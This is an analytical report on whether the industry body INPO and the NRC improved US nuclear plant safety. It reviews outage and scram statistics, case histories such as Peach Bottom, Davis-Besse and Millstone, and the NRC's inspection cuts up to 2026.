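A fairer test is to calculate how often luck alone would produce an accident-free run at least 16 times as long as the wait for the first accident. If the underlying accident rate had never changed, the probability would be 280 ÷ 4,780, or about 6 per cent. It would be about 8 per cent if the true total before the accident was nearer 400 reactor-years. Luck is therefore an unlikely but plausible explanation.

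Engineering models give another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the record. The Nuclear Energy Institute ran the NRC's risk models for six common reactor types twice, once with recent rates of equipment failure and plant upsets and once with older rates. The calculated chance of core damage fell by a factor of 2.7 to 6.8 from the early 1990s. The average for the six types fell from about 1 in 19,000 a year to about 1 in 89,000.

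If every reactor had run at the older level of risk since 1980, the chance of no accident in 4,500 reactor-years would have been about 79 per cent, compared with about 95 per cent at the newer level. An accident-free record was likely either way, so it is only weak evidence that this improvement took place. The models may also be wrong, since they include only the chains of failure that analysts have thought of, and real accidents are too rare to check them well.

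Proof that plants got safer would not show that they are safe enough. *Walking a Nuclear Tightrope*, a critical report on reactor safety, compares the industry to a driver who slows from 90 to 75 miles per hour in a school zone.

### The years when INPO was new

Smaller failures are common enough to study properly. David and colleagues measured the risk that a running reactor would have an unplanned outage, using 5,349 stretches of operation at the 47 plants they studied between 1976 and 1991. More than 70 per cent of these outages began with a scram. The researchers adjusted for how long each reactor had been running, how recently it had refuelled and how long its previous outage had lasted, all of which affect the risk.

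Average risk in 1980–85 was 20 per cent below its level in 1976–79. By 1986–91 it was 49 per cent below that level, plus or minus about five points. The riskiest plants improved most. Of the 15 with the highest risk at the start, 12 had statistically significant reductions, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest.

David and colleagues considered whether experience alone explained the improvement. A plant normally learns quickly at first and then more slowly, but these plants improved faster after 1985, when most were in their second decade. That fits reforms that took years to carry out. Between 1979 and 1988, for example, the number of full-scale control-room simulators at US utilities rose from 12 to 71.

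Luck could also explain some of the pattern, because plants with an unusually bad run tend to do better afterwards whatever anyone does. David and colleagues thought this highly implausible, since plants with unusually good records did not get correspondingly worse. Their estimates support the idea slightly more than they acknowledged, because the only three plants whose estimated risk rose were all among the six best at the start. But those increases were small enough to be noise, and luck would not halve the average risk.

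The study is therefore good evidence that the reforms after Three Mile Island worked, but it cannot separate INPO's effect from the NRC's. Both organizations aimed to reduce scrams, pushed for better training and presumably concentrated on the worst plants. In the late 1980s the NRC also kept several plants shut for years because it considered them unsafe, which gave other owners a strong reason to improve.

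State regulators were changing their behaviour too. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the 1979 accident as a natural experiment that led the NRC to regulate safety more strictly and state and local commissions to refuse more often to let utilities recover their operating costs. A utility that ran its reactor badly in the 1980s could therefore expect pressure from INPO, the NRC and the commission that set its prices.

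One result does support INPO's approach in particular. At ten of the eleven sites in the sample with more than one reactor, the reactors had similar levels of risk that changed in similar ways. Reactors of similar design and age run by different utilities varied much more. This suggests that management matters a great deal, as INPO's founders believed, although reactors on one site also tend to share builders and equipment.

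The study also shows that its measure, outage risk, can miss a safety flaw. Before the accident, Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, next to the reactor that melted, had the lowest outage risk of any plant. It had the same valve flaw that contributed to the accident, but the flaw had not shown up in its outages.

### A model of INPO's effect

The only study designed to isolate INPO's effect is a computer simulation. Camacho reports that 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. That research appears to be a master's thesis, Khan (1998), *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*. Khan modelled how information moves between INPO and the industry, then linked this to an existing model of a nuclear utility to represent what the utility learns from INPO.

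Such a model can show how INPO might improve a plant and how long the benefits might take to appear. It is poor evidence that they did appear, because the modeler has to decide how utilities respond to what INPO tells them. If the modeler assumes that utilities learn from it, simulated shutdowns will tend to fall.

### Does INPO look at the right things?

INPO's evaluators spend much of their time on habits and management, which is useful only if these are related to safety. According to an NRC review of research on safety culture, evidence of a link was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) tested for the link directly at US reactors. Koves worked for INPO and the other two for the NRC.

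The researchers used a survey from the summer of 2010, in which 2,876 workers at 63 sites rated statements about matters such as their managers' commitment to safety and their own willingness to report mistakes. These were 97 per cent of the sites operating in the country. The researchers compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and 2011, seven from the NRC and four from INPO.

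Sites with better culture scores generally performed better. Of the 22 comparisons, 13 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. The correlation between scores and unplanned scrams was −0.37 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Scores therefore accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in scrams in 2010 and 7 per cent in 2011. Sites with low scores in 2010 were also more likely to be under closer NRC oversight in 2011. The rate of worker accidents was not significantly related to the overall score in either year.

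Some of the correlation may exist because scrams affect the survey answers: workers at a plant that has just had several scrams may think less of its management. Their ratings of training correlated at −0.46 with scrams in the year of the survey, but only −0.09 with scrams the year after, which is hard to explain if poor training was causing the scrams. Morrow and colleagues warn that one survey cannot establish cause.

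The survey still gives INPO's methods some support, because it drew partly on INPO's principles and its scores matched records that the NRC kept independently. But it doesn't show that INPO improved any site's culture. INPO oversaw every site in the survey, so there was no comparison group.

### Would plants have improved anyway?

Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told Camacho that INPO's work makes today's levels of safety possible. In a 2026 paper, the NRC's staff listed the reasons for the improvement as plant modifications, better maintenance, extra safety equipment and fewer "single point vulnerabilities", which are parts whose failure alone can shut down a reactor. They did not mention INPO among the reasons. The table compares INPO with the main alternatives.

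| Explanation | Can the data separate it from INPO's effect? |
|---|---|
| New NRC rules and closer inspection | No. They arrived at almost the same time and covered every plant |
| Market pressure to keep running | Partly, for the years around 2000 |
| Ownership by fewer, larger companies | Not so far. Many plants changed owner and pricing rules together |
| Closure of weak plants | Yes. It explains little |
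| Better equipment | No. INPO and the NRC both helped to bring it about |
| Experience | Partly. Improvement sped up when learning should have slowed |

Closures are the easiest explanation to rule out. Scrams averaged 91 a year from 2000 to 2004, and the annual total has since fallen by about 45. For closures to explain that drop, the 13 reactors that shut would each have needed about 3.5 scrams a year, when the national average was 0.9 per reactor. The Nuclear Energy Institute also found that removing closed plants barely changed the averages for the NRC's indicators.

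*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) tests the effect of market pressure more directly. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to compete on price, and some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety. The paper compares changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at the rest. INPO and the NRC oversaw both groups, so any improvement that either body produced across the whole industry should cancel out.

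Hausman found that safety improved after the sales. Sold reactors had fewer sudden shutdowns, fires and serious enforcement actions, although the estimates were noisy because such events are rare. The sold reactors also produced more electricity. The likely reason is that an owner selling into a competitive market loses a lot of money whenever a reactor stops, whereas a regulated utility could often pass its costs on to customers.

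Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of this research. The estimated effect of competition on sudden shutdowns became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009, so the evidence for it is not strong. The safest reading is that competition did no visible harm and may have helped a little, so it probably explains only a small part of the industry's improvement.

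Even Hausman's larger estimate would leave a role for the NRC. In a summary of the research, Hausman writes that the effect relies on a strong regulator able to shut unsafe plants, and might disappear if regulation became less strict. The sales also often transferred a reactor to a different kind of company, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of market prices from that of new managers.

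*Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of reactor licensing, provides some separate evidence for the effect of public scrutiny. Reactors whose operating licences took longer to review had fewer reportable safety events once they were running, even after adjustment for many other differences between reactors. Regulators did not choose at random which reactors to review slowly, so something else may explain the result, but INPO's evaluations of running plants are unlikely to.

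Better equipment and INPO's influence can both be part of the explanation, because somebody had to persuade owners to buy and maintain the equipment. The Nuclear Energy Institute attributes part of the fall in scrams to INPO's campaign against single point vulnerabilities. The NRC's staff also listed the reduction of these vulnerabilities as a cause, but didn't name INPO. This is the clearest path from something INPO did to a safer plant, though the claim about INPO comes from the industry's trade association, in a report that INPO reviewed. The report also credits the NRC's Maintenance Rule, which requires plants to monitor the equipment that matters most to safety.

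Some of INPO's admirers claim far more for it. Devanney, who wants insurers to take over inspecting nuclear plants, writes that the NRC could disappear tomorrow and the plants would run no worse. Devanney offers no data for this claim, and US data could hardly test it, because no large American reactor has run under INPO without the NRC.

### The study that old ratings would allow

Every US nuclear utility has belonged to INPO since the end of 1980, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. They could compare plants by when INPO visited and what grade it gave, but the grades are confidential and INPO does not appear to publish a full list of its visits.

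If INPO released the date and grade of every evaluation more than 20 years old, researchers could match them with the NRC's public records of scrams, precursors and violations at each reactor. They might begin with pairs of plants that had similar records but different grades, say a 2 and a 4. If the plant with the 4 went on to have more trouble, INPO had noticed something that wasn't in the public data.

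But this test would make a successful warning look like a mistake. If a grade of 4 from INPO frightened the owner into fixing the plant, the trouble would never come. Researchers would also need to know whether plants improved because of INPO's visits.

The timing of the visits could help with that, because INPO visited plants on a regular cycle that largely determined when each plant's turn came. Researchers could compare plants INPO had just visited with plants that had similar recent records but were still waiting. If the visits worked, the recently visited plants should have had fewer problems over the following months. This comparison would avoid crediting INPO for plants that were due to recover from a bad run anyway. It would be best to use the dates INPO originally planned, in case it brought forward visits to plants in difficulty.

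There should be enough data. At 66 sites, an evaluation every two years for 20 years would produce about 660 grades. If 10 to 15 per cent of them were a 3 or a 4, as they were in about 2010, researchers would have 66 to 99 low grades to study. Older ratings would be more useful than recent ones, because scrams were several times as common in the late 1980s as they are now. Older ratings should also be less sensitive, since many of the managers criticised in them must have retired.

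INPO might not have to publish the grades. It owned the survey data that Morrow and colleagues used and shared them under its 2007 agreement with the NRC, and the resulting paper did not reveal any site's score. INPO could give researchers access to old grades on similar terms, but outsiders could not then check the results. Removing the plants' names from the data would not help much, because anyone could recognise a plant from its public record of scrams.

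The comparison would still miss some of INPO's effect. INPO's standards and event reports reach every plant at about the same time, and a plant waiting for a visit may already be fixing problems. So INPO might have raised safety everywhere even if recently visited plants did no better than the others. If recently visited plants did better, and NRC inspectors had not stepped up their own work after reading INPO's reports, that would be the first direct evidence that INPO's evaluations make plants safer.

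## What did each overseer see before the worst failures?

INPO's old grades are still secret, but a few of its private warnings became public after plants got into serious trouble. Readers can compare these warnings with NRC records to see what each overseer noticed, how early, and whether the owner listened.

### Peach Bottom, 1987

On 24 March 1987 the NRC received a tip that operators were sleeping in the control room at Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania. A week later it ordered the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to shut down the one reactor still running, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). The NRC found that the sleeping had gone on for at least five months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*.

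INPO had been criticising the plant's managers for more than two years by then. In January 1988 Zack Pate, then INPO's president, set out the history in a letter to the company's board, with evaluation papers attached. The company sent a copy to the NRC, which made it a government record, and the NRC later released it under the Freedom of Information Act. The table combines Pate's account with the list of NRC actions in *Enforcement History* (Gallo, 1987), compiled a week after the shutdown.

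| Date | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1983–84 | Finds problems that recur in later evaluations | Issues three fines, totalling $210,000 |
| January 1985 | Tells the chief executive that standards and accountability are weak | – |
| June 1985 | – | Sees an operator apparently asleep; issues a $25,000 fine over radiation protection |
| January 1986 | Gives the plant a 5, its lowest grade | – |
| April–June 1986 | Pate meets the chief executive privately about an error with the control rods | Fines the company $200,000 for the error and publishes a harsh assessment |
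| October–November 1986 | Raises the grade to 4 | The NRC's chairman meets the chief executive privately |
| February 1987 | – | Issues a $50,000 fine over the dismissal of an employee engaged in legally protected activities |
| March 1987 | – | Orders the shutdown |
| September 1987 | Gives the plant a 5 again | Rejects the company's explanation of what went wrong |
| January 1988 | Writes to the board | – |

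INPO diagnosed the plant's management problems well. In December 1984 its evaluators found that supervisors throughout the plant were unwilling to correct their staff. Plant managers believed head office would overrule them if they enforced high standards. A year later the evaluators recorded 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in how people did their work. Some operators outside the control room were reading unauthorised material on duty, and some control-room staff took over a shift without learning which equipment was out of service.

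These habits made sleeping on shift more likely, but INPO did not discover the sleeping itself. It even raised the plant's grade after an evaluation in October 1986, when the sleeping had probably already begun. Crews know when an INPO team is coming, so they presumably stay awake during the visit.

The NRC came closer to seeing the problem in June 1985, when one of its inspectors saw an operator at the reactor controls with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. Thomas Murley, the NRC's head of reactor regulation, later told Maryland's congressional delegation that the operator denied being asleep and said he had been trying to fool the inspector. The NRC discussed the matter with the company but took no enforcement action. The memo *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room* (Gutierrez, 1987) records a claim that an operator had twice had to wake an NRC inspector.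 The claim had passed through several people before it reached the NRC, and the memo does not establish whether it was true.

Six General Electric engineers finally exposed the problem. Philadelphia Electric had hired them in late 1986 to make its operators more professional. They told the company's managers what they saw, and when that had no effect, they went to the NRC.

By then the company had failed to act adequately on INPO's private warnings for 27 months. In January 1986 Pate wrote that performance would not improve until the chief executive personally accepted the need for change. The chief executive replied that Pate had misread the company's response, and promised to make Peach Bottom one of INPO's highest-rated plants. That March the company started up one of the plant's reactors while the plant still held a 5, INPO's lowest grade, so a 5 clearly did not trigger a shutdown at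 the time. The insurer NEIL presumably knew about the problems too, because it had arranged in 1984 to receive INPO's reports on the company's plants.

Philadelphia Electric was defensive even in private, though INPO argues that publicity makes utilities defensive. The utility's managers came to the January 1986 exit meeting ready to dispute INPO's findings. They won four or five points, and the discussion then dwelt on those. Pate noted that INPO could drop a fifth of the 431 shortfalls and still have far more than at most plants.

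The shutdown did not immediately change the company's attitude. In September 1987 its president told Pate that outside consultants had traced the problems to the plant, not to head office. The next day the head of the consulting firm told Pate the opposite, and said he had made this clear to the company weeks earlier. In October the chief executive asked INPO's team, in effect, why they were telling him about so many problems when he had just reorganised. INPO also had to press hard to see the company's interviews about the sleeping. In one, a witness described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

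Pate's letter to the board blamed senior management and complained that only people at the plant had lost their jobs. He asked the company to show the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. The company forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January. Its president resigned on 3 February, after INPO's criticism became public, according to the local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert (TMIA, 2019).

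The NRC's order stopped the reactors. The shutdown lasted about two years and cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, roughly 500 times the $485,000 in fines the NRC had issued from 1983 until the shutdown. The NRC also proposed a record $1.25 million fine and, for the first time, fined individual operators, 33 in all, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reported. INPO's letter probably had more influence on which executives had to leave, but it arrived nine months after the shutdown and soon became public.

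The case also bears on Peter Bradford's 1980 worry that the two overseers might disagree. The NRC wanted more independent checks on Peach Bottom, and the company responded with a long list of monitors, committees and outside advisers. Pate thought there were too many and warned that they would weaken the managers who were supposed to be in charge. He also warned that the company was using the NRC's presumed wishes "as a crutch".

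### Davis-Besse, 1985

In June 1985, a series of equipment failures and operator errors disabled the feedwater system at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The plant needs this system to keep water flowing to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor.

The NRC had seen the weakness six years before the system failed. In 1979 it recommended a third backup pump to correct a design fault, but it gave the owner time to study alternatives. The owner had still not installed the pump at the time of the failure.

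An NRC team had also inspected the plant in July and August 1984, less than a year before the failure. The team looked mainly at how managers controlled the work, much as INPO does. NRC staff told GAO that this focus had not revealed how much of the equipment might fail. The agency then replaced such reviews with inspections that examine one safety system in depth, from its design to its testing. If inspectors find a fault, they trace it to the management failure behind it.

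INPO's findings at Davis-Besse from those years do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether its evaluators did any better. Good management makes faulty equipment less likely, but the NRC's experience suggests that teams that study mostly management, as INPO's do, can still overlook a pump that won't run.

The owner responded more to the failure than it had to the NRC's advice. Afterwards, the plant set up an independent group of safety engineers to look for problems others had missed.

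### Millstone, 1995–97

In August 1995, George Galatis, an employee at the three-reactor Millstone plant in Connecticut, and a citizens' group called We the People petitioned the NRC about how the plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, moved used fuel out of Unit 1, according to Taylor (1996), in *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1*. They alleged that the company had knowingly broken the rules.

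That autumn NRC investigators found that the plant's refuelling and its cooling of used fuel did not match the safety analysis behind its licence, according to NRC (1998). The company shut Unit 1 for refuelling on 4 November. In January 1996 the NRC put all three reactors on its "Watch List" of problem plants, and in March *Time* magazine put Galatis on its cover.

The NRC then inspected more closely and found many more problems. In September, the NRC (1996) announced that inspectors who visited Units 2 and 3 that spring had found poor control of design changes, an out-of-date safety analysis and a corrective action programme below NRC standards. A month later, the NRC (1996) blamed management and the working environment for continuing problems in handling employees' safety concerns. It ordered the company to write a plan for handling those concerns and to accept outside oversight of the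 plan. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997) sought $2.1 million.

The NRC had less excuse here than at Peach Bottom. Its main business is checking compliance, including whether a plant matches its licence, and it had resident inspectors at the plant. According to the State of Connecticut, a Connecticut advisory council recommended that the NRC be vigilant in checking compliance with its own licensing requirements.

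INPO does not measure plants against their licences, so it might reasonably have missed the fuel problem. It should have been better able to notice that employees were struggling to get managers to listen. If Millstone's staff were as frank with evaluators as INPO believes plant staff generally are, INPO would have heard about this. Perhaps it did, and the company ignored INPO, as Philadelphia Electric had. INPO's grades for Millstone in those years do not appear to be public either, so outsiders cannot tell whether its evaluators missed the problem or failed to get it fixed.

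The industry was more visibly useful after the NRC had acted. Other utilities lent Northeast Utilities whole teams of managers, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Virginia Power took charge of recovering Unit 2, and its executive there, Marty Bowling, blamed Millstone's problems on ineffective leadership. PECO Energy, formerly Philadelphia Electric, was to lead the work on Unit 3, ten years after its own shutdown order. Unit 1 never reopened, because Northeast Utilities decided it was not worth the cost.

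### Davis-Besse, 2002

In early 2002, a crew at Davis-Besse was repairing a cracked nozzle, one of the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, when the nozzle tipped sideways. On 5 March the owner, FirstEnergy, found that it had tipped because acid had eaten a hole through 6.63 inches of steel beside it. Only a thin stainless-steel liner still held in the reactor's high-pressure water, and it was not designed to do so. GAO (2004) described the damage as the most serious safety issue at a US commercial plant since Three Mile Island.

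The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction. Where the water leaks and dries, it leaves white crystals that do little harm. But wet acid corrodes ordinary steel, and the rust turns the deposits red or brown. The table draws on the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*.

| Date | At the plant | At the NRC |
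|---|---|---|
| 1990–94 | Engineers propose larger openings for inspecting the lid; managers cancel the work, then repeatedly postpone it | Accepts the industry's view that plants would spot a leak before it did serious damage |
| 1998–99 | Acid eats through nuts on a valve, dissolving one completely | Cites the plant, but never checks whether its remedies worked |
| 1998–2002 | Workers clean acid deposits off air coolers 28 times while the reactor is running | Resident inspectors and their supervisor discuss the symptoms for about three years |
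| May 1999 | Air filters start to collect fine rust, which a laboratory traces to a probable small steam leak | Mentions the rust in inspection reports, then lets the matter drop |
| April 2000 | Staff find red-brown deposits on the lid and restart without removing them all | The senior resident inspector learns of acid on the lid but does not investigate or tell his supervisor |
| Autumn 2001 | FirstEnergy resists an NRC request to inspect its nozzles by the end of the year | Prepares an order to shut the plant, then accepts a delay until 16 February |

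The task force concluded that people had the information they needed to prevent this but did not put it together. The leak was below the limit in the plant's licence, which was one reason the NRC's regional staff did not worry about it. They were treating compliance as safety, a mistake the Kemeny Commission had found in the industry in 1979. The NRC's managers also regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer and were busy with plants they considered worse.

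The assumption that plants would notice a leak in time was weak to begin with. Tests had shown that boric acid could eat away about four inches of steel a year. At that rate, it could get through the lid in about 20 months, less than the time between the refuelling shutdowns of 2000 and 2002. Some NRC staff knew about the tests, but many did not.

FirstEnergy had even more reason to know. In May 2001 one of its engineers told an industry workshop, in a talk on the corroded valve, that red or brown deposits mean serious corrosion. There had been red-brown deposits on the plant's own reactor a year earlier. Between 1991 and 2001 the plant also cut its engineering staff from 218 to 123, and in 2000 it disbanded the group of safety engineers it had created after the 1985 failure.

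INPO almost certainly missed the danger too. The task force thought the corrosion began around 1996. At its usual pace, INPO would have evaluated the plant three or four times between then and the discovery. The task force wrote that some third-party reviews had noted the history of leaks and the corroded valve without connecting them to the other symptoms. INPO's evaluations were presumably among these reviews. INPO's last grade for the plant before the discovery does not seem to have been published.

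INPO's response suggests that it thought it had fallen short. *INPO and Safety Culture* (Felgate, 2003), a talk by an INPO vice president, describes a working group on the lessons of Davis-Besse and a report to the industry in November 2002. INPO blamed an excessive focus on production, weak independent oversight and several missed opportunities. It told every plant to list abnormal conditions that had gone unexplained for a long time, which at Davis-Besse would have included the clogged coolers and rusty filters. It also planned to develop better ways of detecting a decline in safety culture, which it probably would not have needed if its evaluators had caught the decline at Davis-Besse.

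The NRC deserves some credit for the discovery, because the crew was working on the nozzles only after the agency had insisted on inspections. It had asked for them after other plants of similar design found dangerous cracks. But GAO also criticised the NRC for letting FirstEnergy delay the inspections. The NRC's Inspector General concluded in December 2002 that a wish to limit the company's costs had strongly influenced the NRC's decision. *Davis-Besse*, a presentation to the NRC two months later by the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an anti-nuclear group, made the same charge.

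After the damage was discovered, the NRC gave the lid a red finding, according to Public Citizen, and fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, according to the NRC. In January 2006 the Department of Justice announced that the company's nuclear subsidiary would pay $28 million under an agreement that deferred its prosecution for misleading the NRC. Juries later convicted two former employees and acquitted a contractor. It took until 2009 for FirstEnergy to satisfy the NRC that it had fixed its organisational problems.

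### Did the NRC already know what INPO knew?

NRC staff told GAO in 1991 that resident inspectors already knew about any significant safety problem in an INPO report. Two years later, Public Citizen compared 56 leaked INPO reports and evaluations with the NRC's public assessments of the same plants, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. The group concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues INPO raised in all eight areas INPO evaluated.

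That result is weaker than it sounds, because the NRC could have covered most of INPO's points and still missed something in each area. The NRC also had no duty to pursue every shortfall from INPO's higher standards, and its inspectors might have known about problems that it left out of its periodic assessments. The comparison shows that the public was missing some of what INPO had found, but not that the NRC's inspectors were unaware of it.

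Peach Bottom allows a closer check because both sets of documents are now public. In January 1985, INPO told the chief executive that managers defended old habits and did not hold people accountable. In June 1986, the NRC's assessment described complacency, weak accountability and defensive management. The two overseers agreed on the main problem, but INPO told the owner about it 17 months earlier. This gives the NRC staff's claim some support.

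But knowing about a problem was not enough. At Peach Bottom the NRC had seen an operator apparently asleep, and at Davis-Besse its inspectors knew about the leaks, the rust and the acid on the reactor lid. The NRC might still have learned something from an INPO report that explained how such facts fitted together. INPO could have offered that explanation at Peach Bottom, but it probably had none for Davis-Besse in 2002.

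### Who exposed the problems?

Neither overseer's routine inspections exposed the trouble in any of these cases. Contract engineers reported the sleeping operators, an employee challenged practices at Millstone, a repair crew came across the hole at Davis-Besse, and the 1985 feedwater problem became apparent only when the system failed. The NRC's wider record was similar. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a critical report by the Project on Government Oversight, quotes a GAO finding that plant owners were the first to identify all 16 significant events of 1993.

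An owner's staff are at the plant all day, so they would notice most equipment failures first. But the contract engineers at Peach Bottom and Galatis at Millstone saw their managers tolerating the problem and took it to the NRC. The NRC could then investigate and keep a reactor shut until the owner reformed. INPO could not keep a reactor shut, even when it had understood the owner's failings before the NRC did.

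But these plants are a biased sample. If INPO quietly persuades an owner to fix a dangerous plant, there is no scandal or public inquiry, so the famous failures make private pressure look less effective than it is. There may also have been failures that nobody discovered. If the nozzle at Davis-Besse had not tipped, the hole beside it might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Pate's correspondence gives a rare indication of what is missing. He told Philadelphia Electric in January 1986 that INPO had evaluated 44 plants since the end of 1984 and had given its lowest grade to only three besides Peach Bottom. He did not name them. In July 1988 the NRC's list of plants that could not restart without its permission also contained Peach Bottom and three others: Pilgrim, Browns Ferry and Sequoyah.

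If those were Pate's three, INPO had correctly identified the country's worst plants but failed to turn any of them around in time. If they were different plants, INPO may have helped three weak plants recover without the public knowing, while overlooking how bad some others were. INPO could settle the question by releasing the three grades, which are now about 40 years old.

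## Has the NRC cut its own oversight because INPO exists?

In 1982, the NRC openly reduced its own inspections because of INPO, and since 1985 it has relied on INPO to check most plant training. It gave other reasons for its much larger cut in 2026, although its chairman has defended that cut by pointing to the industry's own safety culture.

### Fewer management inspections in 1982

Around the time of the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC was sending teams of experienced inspectors to judge how well plant managers controlled the work. GAO counted three of these inspections in fiscal year 1979, five in 1980 and ten in 1981. In 1982 the NRC cut them to between three and six a year, "in recognition that similar evaluations" were being done by INPO.

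The NRC was familiar with the INPO evaluations it relied on. Members of its teams had joined some of INPO's visits, and the staff responsible told GAO that INPO's evaluations were more comprehensive than the NRC's own. The reduction was also small, because the NRC carried out about 6,000 other inspections a year.

But besides judging plants, the teams checked the quality of inspections by the NRC's regional offices and assessed whether INPO was effective. So when the NRC scaled back the teams' work because INPO was doing well, it also reduced the checks it had used to reach that conclusion.

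The NRC dropped these inspections a few years later, after the 1985 failure at Davis-Besse led it to examine equipment more closely. By 1991, GAO had found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, though GAO objected that the NRC had withheld safety notices.

### A training programme in place of a rule

In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress told the NRC to issue "regulations, or other appropriate Commission regulatory guidance" on training plant staff. The NRC chose guidance, and in March 1985 it published a policy statement endorsing INPO's accreditation of training programmes. It put off writing a rule for at least two years to see how the industry did.

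According to an NRC history of the policy, INPO had set up an academy to run accreditation by September 1985, and within five months it had accredited 131 programmes at 31 sites. Its president, Zack Pate, threatened to publicly identify utilities that missed its deadlines, even though INPO usually argues that publicity makes utilities defensive.

Public Citizen thought the law required a binding rule and sued. The D.C. Circuit appeals court dismissed its first case in 1988. The group had sued too late to challenge the 1985 statement, and it could not challenge the NRC's refusal to write a rule because the agency had not yet refused when the group sued. Later that year the NRC reviewed INPO's programme, judged it effective and amended the policy statement. Public Citizen sued again in January 1989.

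This time Public Citizen won. On 17 April 1990 the court held that the NRC had reopened the question by reconsidering its policy and keeping it. The rest of the case was largely about the word "requirements". The Act said that the regulations or guidance "shall establish" instructional "requirements" for training programmes. The judges accepted that "guidance" was ambiguous but held that a requirement has to be mandatory, according to the summary in ELR's *Public Citizen v. NRC* (1990). The NRC therefore could not meet its duty with a non-binding policy statement.

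The Justice Department's *Nuclear Management and Resources Council, Inc., Petitioner v. Public Citizen, et al* (1990), a brief to the Supreme Court, replied reasonably that Congress had no reason to offer guidance as an alternative if it wanted only binding rules. It added that the NRC already inspected training and could issue orders if the training was poor. Four other judges on the appeals court disagreed with the ruling. One of them, Judge Williams, suggested that the NRC could write regulations that kept most of the flexibility it wanted. The brief reported that the agency hoped to do so while disrupting INPO's programme as little as possible. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that November.

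The resulting rule, in the NRC's *Training and Qualification of Nuclear Power Plant Personnel* (1993), requires each plant to work out what a job demands, set learning objectives, design and run the training, test the trainees, and revise the programme based on how they perform at work. The rule covers nine groups of staff, from shift supervisors to chemistry technicians. Separate regulations cover licensed control-room operators.

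Public Citizen had won a binding rule, but INPO went on doing most of the checking. The NRC accepted a properly run, INPO-accredited programme as a way to comply with the rule, though it did not make accreditation compulsory. It expected accredited programmes to need no changes, and it renamed one group of staff to match INPO's term.

The system still broadly works that way. The NRC nominates some members of the accrediting board, observes some of INPO's visits and reviews changes to its criteria. It can also inspect any plant's training itself. Scott Morris, a former NRC official who now advises the industry, told Camacho that the agency had in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO. That fairly describes the daily work, but the NRC remains legally responsible. If a plant has no accreditation, the NRC inspects its programme directly.

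Training is therefore the clearest lasting case of the NRC reducing its own oversight because of INPO's work. It is also the best safeguarded, because the public can read the rule and the NRC has to step in where INPO is absent.

### The proposals of 2019

At a public meeting with INPO in July 2019, the NRC announced proposals for fewer and narrower baseline inspections and a larger role for plants' self-assessments, according to Gunter (2019) on the website Beyond Nuclear International. Gunter wrote that industry watchdogs often call INPO "the shadow regulator" and described fears that it would quietly take over the work the NRC gave up and leave no public record. Two days before the meeting, leaders of several congressional committees had written to the NRC to press for thorough public consultation.

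The choice of meeting made the suspicion understandable but is weak evidence that INPO was the reason for the proposals. Gunter quotes no NRC official who cited INPO's evaluations as grounds for inspecting less. A plant's assessment of itself is also different from an assessment by INPO, and less independent.

Little of the plan seems to have taken effect for several years. In one of its larger inspections, the NRC sends a team to judge how well a plant finds and fixes its own problems. The commissioners debated this inspection repeatedly over the next seven years, according to *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, but in early 2026 the team still came every two years. NRC staff went back to the 2019 recommendations when they prepared the 2026 overhaul.

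### The cuts of March 2026

On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved the largest change to the Reactor Oversight Process since it began. The table shows the baseline inspection hours that NRC staff had proposed for a typical site.

| Area | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
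| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem resolution, performance indicators and event follow-up | 327 | 165 |
| **Total** | **2,018** | **1,245** |

This is a cut of 38 per cent, the figure that the NRC (2026) announced after the vote. But the commissioners had changed the plan. The staff wanted an engineering team to spend 175 hours at each site every year, and the commissioners decided that it should come every three years, which averages 58 hours a year. The staff also wanted to abolish the routine team inspection of problem resolution. The commissioners kept a smaller version every three years, which adds back 35 hours a year. Both averages come from two NRC engineers, Obadina and Siwy, in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*. If the rest of the plan stays the same, the new total is:

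1,245 − 117 + 35 = 1,163 hours a year

The real cut is therefore about 42 per cent. Crowell pointed out when voting on the plan that the staff's comparison also leaves out a peak of nearly 2,400 hours between 2007 and 2012. The NRC is cutting its baseline inspections by slightly more than half from that peak.

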